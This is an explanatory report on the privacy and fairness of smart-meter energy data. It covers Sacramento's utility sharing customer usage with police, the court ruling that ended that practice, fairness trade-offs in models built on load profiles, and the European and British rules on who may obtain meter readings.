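The response depended on the household's monthly total. Households that had used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a letter about possible cannabis growing at the address and had 30 days to correct any violation. If they did not contact the police, the city usually asked SMUD for newer data and investigated if the pattern continued. Above 8,000 kWh, officers generally investigated without sending a letter, for example by looking at the house from outside, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

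The threshold was once much higher, at 7,000 kWh a month in 2014, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). In October 2015, police asked for buildings using 5,000 kWh or more, according to a form in the request log in EFF's *AALN v SMUD* (2025). The city says it lowered the threshold, most recently in 2022, because growers had switched to more efficient equipment. But a lower threshold also includes more ordinary homes. Privacy Guides reports that SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such high consumption, and that one analyst had used 3,500 kWh in the previous month.

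The city stressed that it never asked for or received detailed meter readings. It received monthly totals and SMUD's assessment of the usage pattern. But to make that assessment, SMUD had to look at the load profile. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) explains that its analysts work with hourly readings, which the meters send every four hours. The police therefore learned something about when a household used electricity without seeing any hourly readings. How much they learned is disputed. The city argued that a 12-hour pattern reveals nothing meaningful about people's lives, and according to SMUD, the residents' own expert conceded that hourly data can at most confirm whether a home is occupied.

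### The police's reasons

The City of Sacramento argued that illegal growing in houses brings violent crime, electrical fires and hazardous substances into residential areas, and that much of this harm would already have happened if officers waited for neighbours to complain. It said it knew of no other effective way to find such houses early, and cited an expert report that traced nearly 97% of the city's investigations of illegal growing to SMUD's data.

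The dangers are a good reason to look for these houses, but the 97% is weak evidence that the program worked well. It is the share of investigations that began with SMUD's data, not the share of flagged homes where officers found cannabis. Police who receive a new list of addresses every few months will probably start most of their investigations from it, even if it is inaccurate. The figure of 33,000 tips has the same limitation because it counts homes SMUD reported, not growers.

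### Why most flags can be wrong

When an offence is rare, even a rule that seldom makes mistakes will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that one home in 1,000 contains an illegal grower, and that a rule catches 90% of the growers but also flags 2% of all other homes. In an invented city of 100,000 homes, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Growers (100) | 90 | 10 |
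| Other homes (99,900) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The rule classifies 98% of homes correctly, yet only 90 of the 2,088 homes it flags, or about 4%, belong to growers. For half of the flags to be correct, the rule could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 99,900 homes without growers, fewer than one in 1,000.

Growers may have been more common than this. According to EFF, the head of the city's cannabis office said in 2017 that an estimated 1,000 homes in Sacramento were being used to grow cannabis illegally. If the city had 200,000 homes, that would be one in 200, and about 18% of the same rule's flags would be correct. However, EFF alleges that the estimate came from SMUD's lists, in which case it may include many homes where nobody was growing cannabis.

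A second test can make the flags considerably more accurate. If the 2,088 flagged homes also had to show a lighting pattern, and 90% of the growers but only 10% of the others did, the list would shrink to 81 growers and 200 other homes. About 29% of the flags would then be correct. This is the best argument for Sacramento's combination of a threshold and a pattern. In practice, the second test would probably remove fewer innocent homes, because some other large loads also run on a schedule. A heated swimming pool on a timer, for example, could raise a home's total and produce a regular daily block of use.

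The court papers describe several false alarms. In 2018 the daughter of one customer on a list explained that her elderly mother always kept the lights on because she worried about her safety. Other customers were mining cryptocurrency, which keeps computers running around the clock. When sending one list, an SMUD analyst warned the police that it might include some heavy users who were not growing cannabis. The city did not deny that such mistakes happened. It said this was why it generally sent a letter or investigated further and did not seek a warrant based on electricity use alone.

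### Alfonso Nguyen

A false suspicion of growing cannabis brought armed officers to one resident's gate. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, Nguyen (2025) gave a sworn account of two visits from county sheriff's deputies. He is a college counsellor who lives with his elderly mother and has never grown cannabis. He has a spinal cord injury, charges an electric wheelchair at home, and has to run heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature properly.

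In May 2020, two deputies arrived unannounced at Nguyen's house and one demanded to search it. When Nguyen asked why, the deputy replied that SMUD had told the sheriff's office that the home used a lot of electricity. Nguyen refused to let them in without a warrant. The deputy put a hand over his holstered gun, called Nguyen a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD at first denied disclosing Nguyen's data, but admitted it a few days later.

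During the earlier visit, between 2015 and 2017, a deputy pushed the door open, pushed Nguyen aside and searched the house without a warrant, but found nothing. The link with electricity data is weaker for this visit, because the petition gives only the residents' belief that SMUD's data prompted it.

The sheriff's office is separate from the city police and was not a party to the lawsuit, so the city's system of warning letters did not protect Nguyen. The pattern test should have helped him, since almost constant heating or cooling does not use electricity in the same pattern as a lamp on a 12-hour timer. But he says the deputy mentioned only the amount of electricity. A rule based on totals is especially risky for people whose illness or disability requires a lot of power, and they may have to reveal their medical condition to clear themselves.

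### Did the program target Asian residents?

EFF alleges that household energy data was used against residents. According to its petition, the city imposed nearly $100 million in penalties in about two years, and 86% of the penalties in the two years before September 2019 went to owners with recognisably Asian names. That share is high, but it does not by itself show that SMUD or the police singled out Asian owners. To establish that, one would need to know how many of the properties with illegal cannabis had Asian owners and how the police chose which properties to investigate.

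The petition also alleges that an analyst at SMUD left homes in a mostly white neighbourhood out of a search, and that a police officer deleted the non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on. It describes a text message in which an analyst pointed out to an officer that two customers were Asian.

SMUD disputes much of this. It questions whether the text message is genuine, because the analyst did not recognise it and SMUD has no record of it. It accepts that in 2018 the police returned a shortened list and asked for more information, but says there is no evidence that its staff helped choose the names. Its reply does not settle what the police officer did.

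In a 2017 email exchange, whose wording SMUD does not dispute, an analyst described a house as one that had recently started growing "and is Asian". The analyst also found it interesting that records from Experian, a credit-reporting company, listed several Asian people at another address. SMUD says the exchange began with a tip describing the suspects as Asian, and that its analyst was only confirming the description. This may explain why the analyst mentioned ethnicity, but a resident's ethnicity has no bearing on whether the electricity use is suspicious. The exchange also shows that the analyst combined meter data with commercial records about the people at an address.

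The meter does not record ethnicity, and SMUD reports that the residents' expert accepted that meter data cannot reveal race. If there was bias, it entered through names, outside records and people's choices about which homes to pursue. The city said that from 2023 the civilian employee removed the names before officers received the final list. That could reduce the risk of bias, but the main allegations date from before 2020.

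The lawsuit's two legal claims concerned unreasonable searches and the confidentiality of electricity data, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone had discriminated. SMUD argued that the residents had "all but abandoned" the discrimination accusation by the time of the hearing.

### What the court decided

California law forbids a publicly owned electricity supplier to disclose a customer's consumption data, with some exceptions. One requires disclosure when the police request the data in connection with an "ongoing investigation". The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had printed those words on the form that the police filled in.

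On 20 November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, without any report or evidence of a crime, did not count as an ongoing investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, defines the violation narrowly. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) broke the law by supplying names, addresses and consumption data in response to requests that were made on its own pre-printed form, based on zip codes and repeated in cycles. The ruling does not prevent the police from asking about a particular home they are already investigating.

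The residents lost on the other points, including all claims against the city and its police chief. The constitutional claim failed because the court saw no constitutional privacy interest in a monthly total. The city had relied on a 1999 appeal ruling that the quantity of electricity delivered to a home reveals nothing intimate about what happens inside. EFF objects that this reasoning overlooks the search itself, in which SMUD went through detailed readings at the police's request and gave them its conclusions. The objection is serious because the pattern test requires more detailed data than a monthly total.

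The judge also found that the Asian American Liberation Network, a community organisation that had joined the lawsuit, lacked legal standing. Only Nguyen and the third petitioner, the lawyer Khurshid Khoja, won relief. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving the police customer information by zip code under this exception when there is no ongoing investigation. It gives SMUD 60 days to report what it has done to comply.

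Among its other defences, SMUD had argued that customers consented to the sharing through its privacy policy, and that anyone who objected could have an analogue meter for $145 plus $14 a month, or $313 in the first year. The judge did not accept the consent argument, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026).

In February, SMUD (2026) contested the residents' bill for court costs. In March, EFF and its partner law firm asked for about $2.09 million in legal fees, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 April.

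The program had already dwindled by the time of the ruling. SMUD received only five zip-code requests in 2024 and none in 2025 before it filed its defence in August. The city police sent their last request in November 2024. SMUD attributes the decline to the decriminalisation of cannabis, but California's voters legalised home growing in 2016, and the police continued their requests for another eight years. The lawsuit, filed in September 2022, may also have contributed.

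### Other uses by officials and companies

Officials had used electricity records against residents before smart meters existed. In the case behind the 1999 ruling, police asked a California utility, without a warrant, to install an extra meter on a pole to check whether somebody was stealing electricity to grow cannabis. The meter showed that far more electricity reached the house than the customer was paying for. Police used this to help obtain a search warrant, and found cannabis. The data supported a suspicion about one house, which is quite different from searching every home in a zip code for suspects.

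Customer records can be dangerous even without meter readings. EFF recounts that in 1994 a public utility in Tennessee gave a police informant's address to an unknown caller, as the state's public records law required, and the informant was then murdered. California tightened its rules for public utilities in 1997.

There is much less evidence on companies. Privacy researchers worry that an insurer might raise the premium of someone whose home is often empty, or that a lender might turn down an applicant whose load profile suggests unemployment. But none of the studies discussed in earlier sections reported that an insurer, lender, landlord, tax office or benefits office had acted on such a prediction. The closest they came to commercial use was work with utilities on advice and offers for the utilities' own customers.

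The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that companies are not using energy data against residents. An applicant who is refused a loan may never learn which data the lender used. The Sacramento program involved two public bodies and ran for about eight years before anyone sued. EFF told the court that the residents' lawyers then had to work through nearly 100,000 pages of documents, question seven witnesses under oath and subpoena other local governments to establish how the program worked.

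There are also practical reasons to expect fewer cases among insurers and lenders than among the police. SMUD already held its customers' names, addresses and hourly readings, and the police could get what they wanted by submitting a form. An outside company would first have to obtain the readings, either from the supplier or with the household's permission. What it was looking for, such as unemployment, would also be harder to detect, because a person who spends the day at home uses far less electricity than a room full of lamps.

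## When does a model built on energy data discriminate?

If a supplier infers from a customer's load profile that they have retired, it has learned something private, even if it never uses the information. If it then denies them a cheaper tariff because they are retired, it also treats them worse than others. And if the customer is really a 40-year-old translator who works from home, they lose the tariff because of a false inference, the same kind of mistake that brought deputies to Alfonso Nguyen's gate. A more accurate program would make fewer such mistakes, but it would expose more people's private lives and would still deny the tariff to customers who really are retired.

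### Direct, indirect and proxy discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. A rule that gives women a smaller discount would be an example. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The corresponding American terms are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", though the exact tests differ between legal systems.

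In proxy discrimination, a decision depends on a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, as midday electricity use can stand in for retirement. A company may choose the feature on purpose because it wants fewer elderly customers, which is direct discrimination in disguise. But a program can also arrive at the same rule unintentionally, for example if customers with high midday use have been less profitable. Strack and Yang (2025) argue in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* that a ban on using protected characteristics may have little effect, since a company with rich data can use many other variables instead.

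### Why deleting a column is not enough

A model can still discriminate after a company deletes gender or income from its database, because the load profile carries some of the same information. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, trained a forecasting program on five years of daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, with and without 22 survey attributes such as number of occupants, floor area and appliances. Adding the attributes hardly changed accuracy, and they accounted for 0.1% of the program's total improvement from all inputs.

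Neupane gives two likely reasons. The survey answers differed little between homes, and each home's past consumption already described its habits more precisely than a list of appliances could. If the second reason is right, deleting the columns removes very little information. However, the survey did not cover income or gender, and the readings reveal gender weakly at best. A proxy can still affect a group without reliably identifying individuals. In the invented group where more women than men cooked in the evening, a surcharge on evening use would cost women more on average, even though nobody could tell from one home's readings who lives there.

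Removing every trace of the group from the readings does not work either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, features that carry no trace of the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, are useless for predicting that outcome. Partial removal is possible but reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the difference between the groups.

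### A discount for flexible homes

Suppose that a supplier offers a discount to homes that it predicts can move some of their electricity use out of the evening peak. The model looks at how much the time of a home's evening peak varies from day to day. It has no data on who looks after children or sick relatives, but people who have to serve dinner at six every evening have a very regular peak. The supplier has 800 customers who are childless workers and 800 who are carers:

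| | Childless workers | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that could shift their use | 700 | 300 |
| Homes that get the offer | 640 (80%) | 320 (40%) |
| Could shift, but get no offer | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Could not shift, but get the offer | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Share of offers that go to homes that could shift | 98% | 84% |

The selection rate, which is the share of a group that gets the offer, is half as high for carers as for the other group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a rule of thumb from American employment law that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard the discount looks unfair. However, the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, overlooking 10% of the homes that could shift their use and wrongly selecting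 10% of those that could not. The supplier could argue that carers get fewer offers only because fewer of them can shift their use.

The same offers could also come from a much worse model. Suppose that 480 of the carers could shift, perhaps by putting the washing machine on a timer, and that 300 of the 320 offers went to them. The selection rates would still be 80% and 40%, but the model would miss 180 of the 480 carers who could shift, or 38%, against 10% of the childless workers. The supplier can calculate selection rates by counting its offers, but to calculate error rates it has to know who could have shifted, which it normally can't observe in homes that never got the discount.

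### Why the fairness measures conflict

In the first version of the example, equalising the selection rates would make the error rates unequal. If the supplier made offers to 640 carers, at least 340 would go to carers who could not shift, because only 300 could. That is at least 68% of the carers who could not shift, compared with 10% of the childless workers who could not. If the supplier instead cut the offers to childless workers to 320, at least 380 of the 700 who could shift would get no offer. That is at least 54%, compared with 10% of the carers who could shift.

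Equal error rates, in turn, produce unequal precision. If a share b of a group could shift, and the offer reaches a share r of those homes and a share w of the others, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + w × (1 − b))

With r = 0.9 and w = 0.1 for everyone, precision is 98% for the childless workers (b = 0.875) and 84% for the carers (b = 0.375). The supplier might use this gap to argue for giving carers a smaller discount.

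Matsui Smola and Smola compare three fairness requirements: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same probability in each group. When base rates differ between groups, a score can meet two of these only if it is perfect or useless. The conflict became well known in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups.

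*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses an invented mortgage example to show how a program can meet both fairness criteria and still be useless. A third of experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers do. In both groups, the program selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Its selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, but it picks applicants no better than a lottery would.

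*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses examples from medicine and the courts to explain that the measure that matters most depends on the decision. When a test only triggers a second look, the main concern may be the people it misses, while in a decision to detain somebody it is the people wrongly flagged. A discount or an offer of free insulation resembles the first case, because the household harmed is the one that should have received the offer but didn't. A refusal of credit is closer to the second case.

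### Unequal forecasts

A supplier may use energy forecasts to decide which households qualify for a tariff, though a forecast does no harm by itself. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models' week-ahead forecasts for London homes, which a commercial classification sorts into four social groups.

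| Group | Share of homes | Mean squared error, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 39.4% | 0.221 to 0.233 |
| Comfortable | 27.4% | 0.120 to 0.124 |
| Adversity | 31.9% | 0.104 to 0.108 |
| Challenged | 1.3% | 0.134 to 0.192 |

The errors were largest for affluent homes. These homes also use more electricity at peak times, and squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight, so the models may be no worse for them relative to how much they use. The result for the "challenged" group is based on seven homes, too few to support a conclusion. The study therefore gives no good evidence that forecasts are less accurate for poor households.

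A forecast can also be accurate and still unfair. *Prejudiced Futures?* (2025) argues, plausibly but without measuring the effect, that models trained on past consumption may carry energy poverty into their predictions. If a family left the heating off last winter because it could not pay, a model would predict that it needs little electricity next winter.

### Unequal bills

The best evidence of unequal bills comes from time-of-use tariffs, which charge everyone the same prices and need no predictions about individual homes. White and Sintov, in *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups*, studied 7,487 households in the south-western United States that a utility had randomly assigned to one of two time-of-use tariffs or to their existing flat rate for a hot summer. On the new tariffs, bills rose more for elderly and disabled people,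 and less for low-income and Hispanic households, than for others, according to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users*. The elderly and disabled households were less likely to cut back on air conditioning and other use at peak times. Disabled and Hispanic people on the new tariffs were also more likely to report seeking medical help because of the heat. The results for Hispanic households show that bills alone are an incomplete measure, because a household can keep its bill down by enduring the heat.

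In Spain, time-of-use prices slightly favoured poorer households. Reguant, Fabra and Wang (2025) used hourly readings from 1.3 million homes in *The Distributional Impacts of Time-Varying Electricity Pricing*. They found that the switch from constant prices lowered low-income households' bills by about €0.60 a month and raised those of the richest fifth by about €0.90. Rich households used a larger share of their electricity at peak times.

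The researchers had no household incomes, only the distribution of incomes in each postal area. They therefore grouped homes into types by their load profiles and by the maximum power in their contracts, and looked for the incomes of each type that would reproduce the known figures for the areas. For example, suppose that 80% of homes in one area are of type A and 20% of type B, and that half of all its households are rich. In a second area the shares of the two types are reversed, and 20% of households are rich. If a and b are the shares of rich households in each type, then

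0.8a + 0.2b = 0.5

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2

The solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. A household of type A is therefore probably rich, although nobody has asked its occupants about their income. Without this step, the effect of time-of-use prices on different income groups would have remained unknown.

However, the results of an audit that relies on inferred incomes are sensitive to its methods. An earlier version of the study, *The Distributional Impacts of Real-Time Pricing* (Cahana, Fabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded that real-time prices, which change every hour with the market, hurt poorer households more. The 2025 version found almost no such effect on average bills, although the bills of the poorest fifth became the most volatile. Other studies also disagree. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) cites one in which low-income households often did worse under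 real-time prices because they had fewer appliances they could run at other times, and another in which they could gain from time-of-use prices because their consumption was steadier.

Uniform prices also favour some customers over others. According to *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (2026), a paper on Denmark, all customers on uniform tariffs pay for the extra network capacity that peak users make necessary. For example, a pensioner who cooks at noon helps pay for the capacity needed when a neighbour charges a car at six in the evening.

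There is less evidence about gender. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *High Home Energy Costs Hit Women Hardest* reports that women are at greater risk than men of heavy energy costs, in both rich and poor countries. That finding is about affordability and does not show that a model or a time-of-use tariff treats women worse. Neither the London nor the Erbil study compared forecast errors by gender.

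### Recruitment for flexible use

Energy companies pay some households to use less at busy times (demand response). The conditions for taking part can exclude people before any model is involved. Users TCP (2024), an international research programme on energy users, describes a British Gas trial that randomised which of 301,140 customers received an email promoting a time-of-use tariff. Customers needed a smart meter with at least six months of data, 80% of it complete, and could not be in debt. Excluding customers in debt may protect people who cannot risk a higher bill, but it also denies a possible saving to some of those who need it most.

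Payments can favour richer households too. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants*, modelled a company that pays households for flexibility and sells the result on the electricity market. In data from a Norwegian trial, the more flexible households had higher incomes, and a company that only maximised its profit favoured flexible households. The researchers then calculated what three fairness rules would do in one scenario:

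| Rule | Households' total gain | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Households provide comparable amounts of energy | +11.9% | −0.7% |
| Households get the same price | +29.4% | −2.3% |
| Households benefit to a similar degree | +50.5% | −6.5% |

These figures come from a model, and although fairness appears to cost little overall, the totals don't show who gains. In a simpler version of the model with two types of household, equal prices never helped the less flexible type. Enforcing all three rules together eliminated the company's profit.

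Being selected can also be a burden. Wei and Wang suggest that homes with an evening peak, which they link to children, are more likely to receive requests to cut their energy use, and that these requests disrupt family life. A fair recruitment program would therefore have to consider who is asked to cut back as well as who gets paid.

### Credit, insurance and advertising

Radovanovic and colleagues name lenders, insurers and advertisers as possible misusers of inferred attributes. No such case is known, but a lender that rejected everyone whom the network of Curbelo Montañez and Hurst labelled "not employed" would turn down 46% of employed applicants who live alone, probably including people who work from home or at night. A record of whether applicants paid their electricity bills on time differs because it concerns their debts, not their daily routine.

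An insurer might have a genuine reason to ask whether a home is often empty, because burglars prefer empty homes. Charging more for empty homes would even favour retired people, carers and others who are in all day. The insurer would find it much harder to defend charging a customer more because high consumption looks like a sign of wealth, especially if the consumption came from an oxygen concentrator. Strack and Yang analyse a rule that requires a monopolist to offer two groups the same range of prices if they cost the same to serve. In their model, both groups can gain, but the advantaged group may gain more, and some members of the disadvantaged group may be unable to afford the product.

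With advertising, the harm is that some people never see an offer. Suppose a company advertises heat-pump grants only to homes that a classifier flags as wealthy, and the classifier flags just 20% of less wealthy homes. The other 80% would not hear about the grant, and they could hardly complain about an advertisement they did not know existed.

### Should a model use sensitive attributes?

The most obvious reason to include sensitive attributes is to improve forecasts, but there is only weak evidence that they do when a model already has a home's past readings. Neupane's 22 attributes brought practically no improvement. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) mentions earlier models that used gender, age group and social class, but does not report how much each attribute contributed.

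The attributes could help more with new customers who have no meter history. *Leveraging Socioeconomic Information and Deep Learning for Residential Load Pattern Prediction* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) predicted typical daily patterns of electricity use in 160 American homes from the size of the home and the occupants' ages, education and income. It reports cutting the error by up to 80%, but its baseline also used these attributes, so the improvement came from a different network design and a better selection of inputs. None of these studies measured how much income or gender improves a forecast.

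A better argument is that a supplier can correct a model's errors for a group only if it knows who belongs to the group. In the version of the discount example where the supplier overlooked 38% of the carers who could shift, it could find more of these carers by applying a lower threshold to carers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows that separate thresholds can produce equal error rates. But two homes with identical readings could then get different decisions because of who lives there, which may be direct discrimination if the law protects the characteristic.

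Sensitive attributes can also be used to direct help to the right people. The University of Strathclyde's *Advancing smart flexible tariffs for an equitable energy transition* suggests, for example, that a household with an elderly member who needs constant heating might benefit from a subsidised standing charge, while a tenant with an electric car might be better off with cheap electricity at night. For this purpose, asking the household is usually more useful than guessing from its meter readings.

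Audits also need the attributes. White and Sintov could detect the larger bill increases among disabled people only because the utility had collected demographic data. But the pricing model does not need access to them. A supplier could ask a random sample of customers about their circumstances, keep the answers separate from the pricing program, and use them only to compare selection rates, errors and bills. This would preserve most of the benefit of auditing without making anybody's price depend on their age or gender.

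The main objection to using the attributes as inputs is that a group's past behaviour can then determine its members' future prices. If few carers shifted their use in the past, a model that uses carer status may deny the discount even to a carer who has just bought a timer. Leaving the attribute out does not fully solve this, because the readings reflect the same history. Without the discount, the 180 carers whom the supplier overlooked have no financial reason to change their routine. If the supplier retrains the model a year later and treats every home that did not shift as unable to, its records will wrongly count those 180 refusals as correct. The supplier could discover the mistake by offering the discount to 100 randomly chosen carers whom the model had rejected. About 38 of them would be able to shift their use.

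## What does the law protect?

In the EU and the UK, a household's load profile is normally personal data, and so is any guess about the occupants that a company stores with it. The law there gives extra protection to facts about health and religion, but not about gender or wealth. In the United States, protection depends largely on the state and on whether a public body or a private company collects the readings.

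### Readings and guesses as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers any information about a person who can be identified. The UK kept most of its rules after leaving the EU. A supplier knows who pays the bill for each meter, so it can link the readings to at least one person. In a family of four, the readings also reflect the habits of three other people, whose names the supplier may not know. Whoever signed the contract usually makes the privacy choices for the whole household.

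In a 2017 case about an examination script, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data too. A note in a supplier's file that a customer is "probably retired" is such an assessment, even if it is wrong. Under the GDPR, using a program to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their economic situation, health or behaviour, is "profiling". Estimating a customer's income from a load profile is therefore profiling. The GDPR does not ban profiling, but a company needs a legal ground for it, as for any other use of personal data.

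Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, although Giaconi and colleagues write that the article requires explicit consent. The Court of Justice (CJEU) described the list as exhaustive in its 2022 judgment in case C-184/20. The other grounds include performing a contract, complying with a legal duty, and pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. A supplier can therefore read a meter for billing without asking for consent. If it relies on consent, the customer must have a free and informed choice about a specific use and must be able to withdraw consent. A sentence in a general privacy policy, like the one SMUD relied on in Sacramento, would be unlikely to qualify as consent.

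Purpose limitation also prevents a supplier from reusing lawfully held readings for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A supplier that collected half-hourly readings for a time-of-use bill could not simply start selling income estimates to lenders. It is less clear whether it could use the same readings to choose which customers get advice about heat pumps. That would depend on how closely the purposes are related, what customers would expect and how the new use would affect them.

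Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. The CJEU explained in the same judgment that processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well, and that a public authority cannot use a lack of resources as an excuse. Suppose a tariff has different prices for night, day and evening. A meter that keeps a running total for each price could send three numbers a month, or 36 a year, and the bill would be just as accurate as one based on 17,520 half-hourly readings. The supplier would need another reason, such as forecasting, to collect the full load profile.

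### Facts that reveal other facts

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include health, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. To use such data, a company needs both one of the six ordinary grounds and an exception, such as explicit consent. Performing a contract is not one of the exceptions. Gender, income, wealth and employment status are not special categories.

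Case C-184/20 concerned ordinary data that reveal something sensitive. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including details about spouses and partners. A partner's name is not sensitive by itself, but publishing it in someone's declaration can reveal that person's sexual orientation. The court ruled that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" belong to the special categories, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

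A load profile might indirectly reveal that a household cooks before dawn during Ramadan or runs an oxygen concentrator all night. Read literally, the ruling could therefore turn many load profiles into special-category data. A supplier would then need explicit consent or another exception even to prepare a half-hourly bill. One objection is that a partner's name makes the conclusion almost certain, while no study has shown that half-hourly readings can identify believers or people who are ill.

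Later rulings have weakened that objection. In 2023, in a case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the court held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data about the customer, even though the medicine might be for someone else. None of these cases concerned electricity, so it is still unclear whether the stricter rules cover an ordinary load profile. A customer would have a much clearer complaint against a supplier that labels their household "observes Ramadan", because the label itself is about religion. The stricter rules apply to that label even if it is wrong, but they don't cover a guess that a customer is poor, even if it is accurate.

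### Readings stored under a code

Researchers and analytics companies often receive load profiles with a code in place of the customer's name. Such pseudonymous data may be personal data for some holders but not others. The CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) describes a dispute about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymous data are not always personal data for every recipient, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.

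The agency still had to tell people in advance that it would pass on their comments. That duty depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the data. The ruling interpreted a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a supplier would have to tell its customers about sending coded load profiles to an analytics company, even if that company could not identify any home. Whether the company could identify homes is a technical question, since a load profile may itself help to identify the household.

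The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to change the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), by the campaign network EDRi, found that a draft from the member states had apparently dropped this change, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions.

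The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They want to keep the current definition and add wording on pseudonymous data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also support letting companies use sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text creates "massive loopholes for AI".

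None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament had not agreed on its position, and its talks had paused because of disagreements within the largest political group, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. If adopted, the exemption for AI could make it easier to train a classifier on load profiles that reveal illness or religion. It would matter less for income, which has no special protection now.

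### How the Netherlands made smart meters optional

The Dutch government originally wanted to make smart meters compulsory. Under its bill, network operators would have collected electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. Refusing a meter would have been an offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. A legal study for the Dutch consumers' association argued that the plan violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the government had not shown that such detailed collection was necessary.

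In April 2009 the Senate declined to approve the bill. The rollout went ahead only after customers had gained the right to refuse a meter, as Giaconi and colleagues note. The amended law, which parliament passed in 2011, gave households four options:

- keep the old meter
- accept a smart meter but have remote reading switched off
- allow readings only for limited purposes, such as the annual bill, a change of supplier and a summary every two months
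- agree to more detailed readings

The limited readings were the default, so a household that did nothing would send only a handful of totals a year. Because the Dutch compromise protected people mainly by limiting what data left the home, no one had to anticipate what a program might infer. The compromise also made some useful services depend on each household's agreement.

### Who may obtain the readings in Europe

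The EU's Implementing Regulation 2023/1162, adopted in 2023, sets out how households and companies get access to metering data. A household can see its own readings and allow another company, such as an energy adviser or a rival supplier, to receive them. Each arrangement has one body that stores the readings and another that records permissions. The household can see its active permissions and withdraw them. The rules aim to help competitors as well as protect privacy, since a supplier that controlled all the data could make it hard for customers to find a better offer.

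The permission covers access to the data, and the GDPR governs how the recipient uses it. If an adviser receives a year of readings to recommend a tariff, the transfer does not prevent it from also estimating how many people live in the home. The household would have to rely on the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, and might never discover the estimate.

In Great Britain, the suppliers' licences regulate how much detail they may collect. Under the original rules, still relevant to households on older terms, the customer's choices depended on the resolution:

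| Readings | What the supplier needed |
|---|---|
| Monthly | no permission, if used for billing and other regulated duties |
| Daily | to inform the customer and give them a chance to object |
| Half-hourly | the customer's consent |
| Any resolution, for marketing | the customer's consent |

Under newer terms, suppliers collect half-hourly readings unless the household chooses daily ones. The supplier may use these readings for forecasting and for settlement, which compares the electricity each supplier bought for each half hour with what its customers used. It still needs consent to use them for marketing. The change makes economic sense because a supplier that pays for its customers' real half-hourly use has an incentive to help them avoid peak times. But many people never change a default, so far more detailed load profiles will leave British homes than under the old rules.

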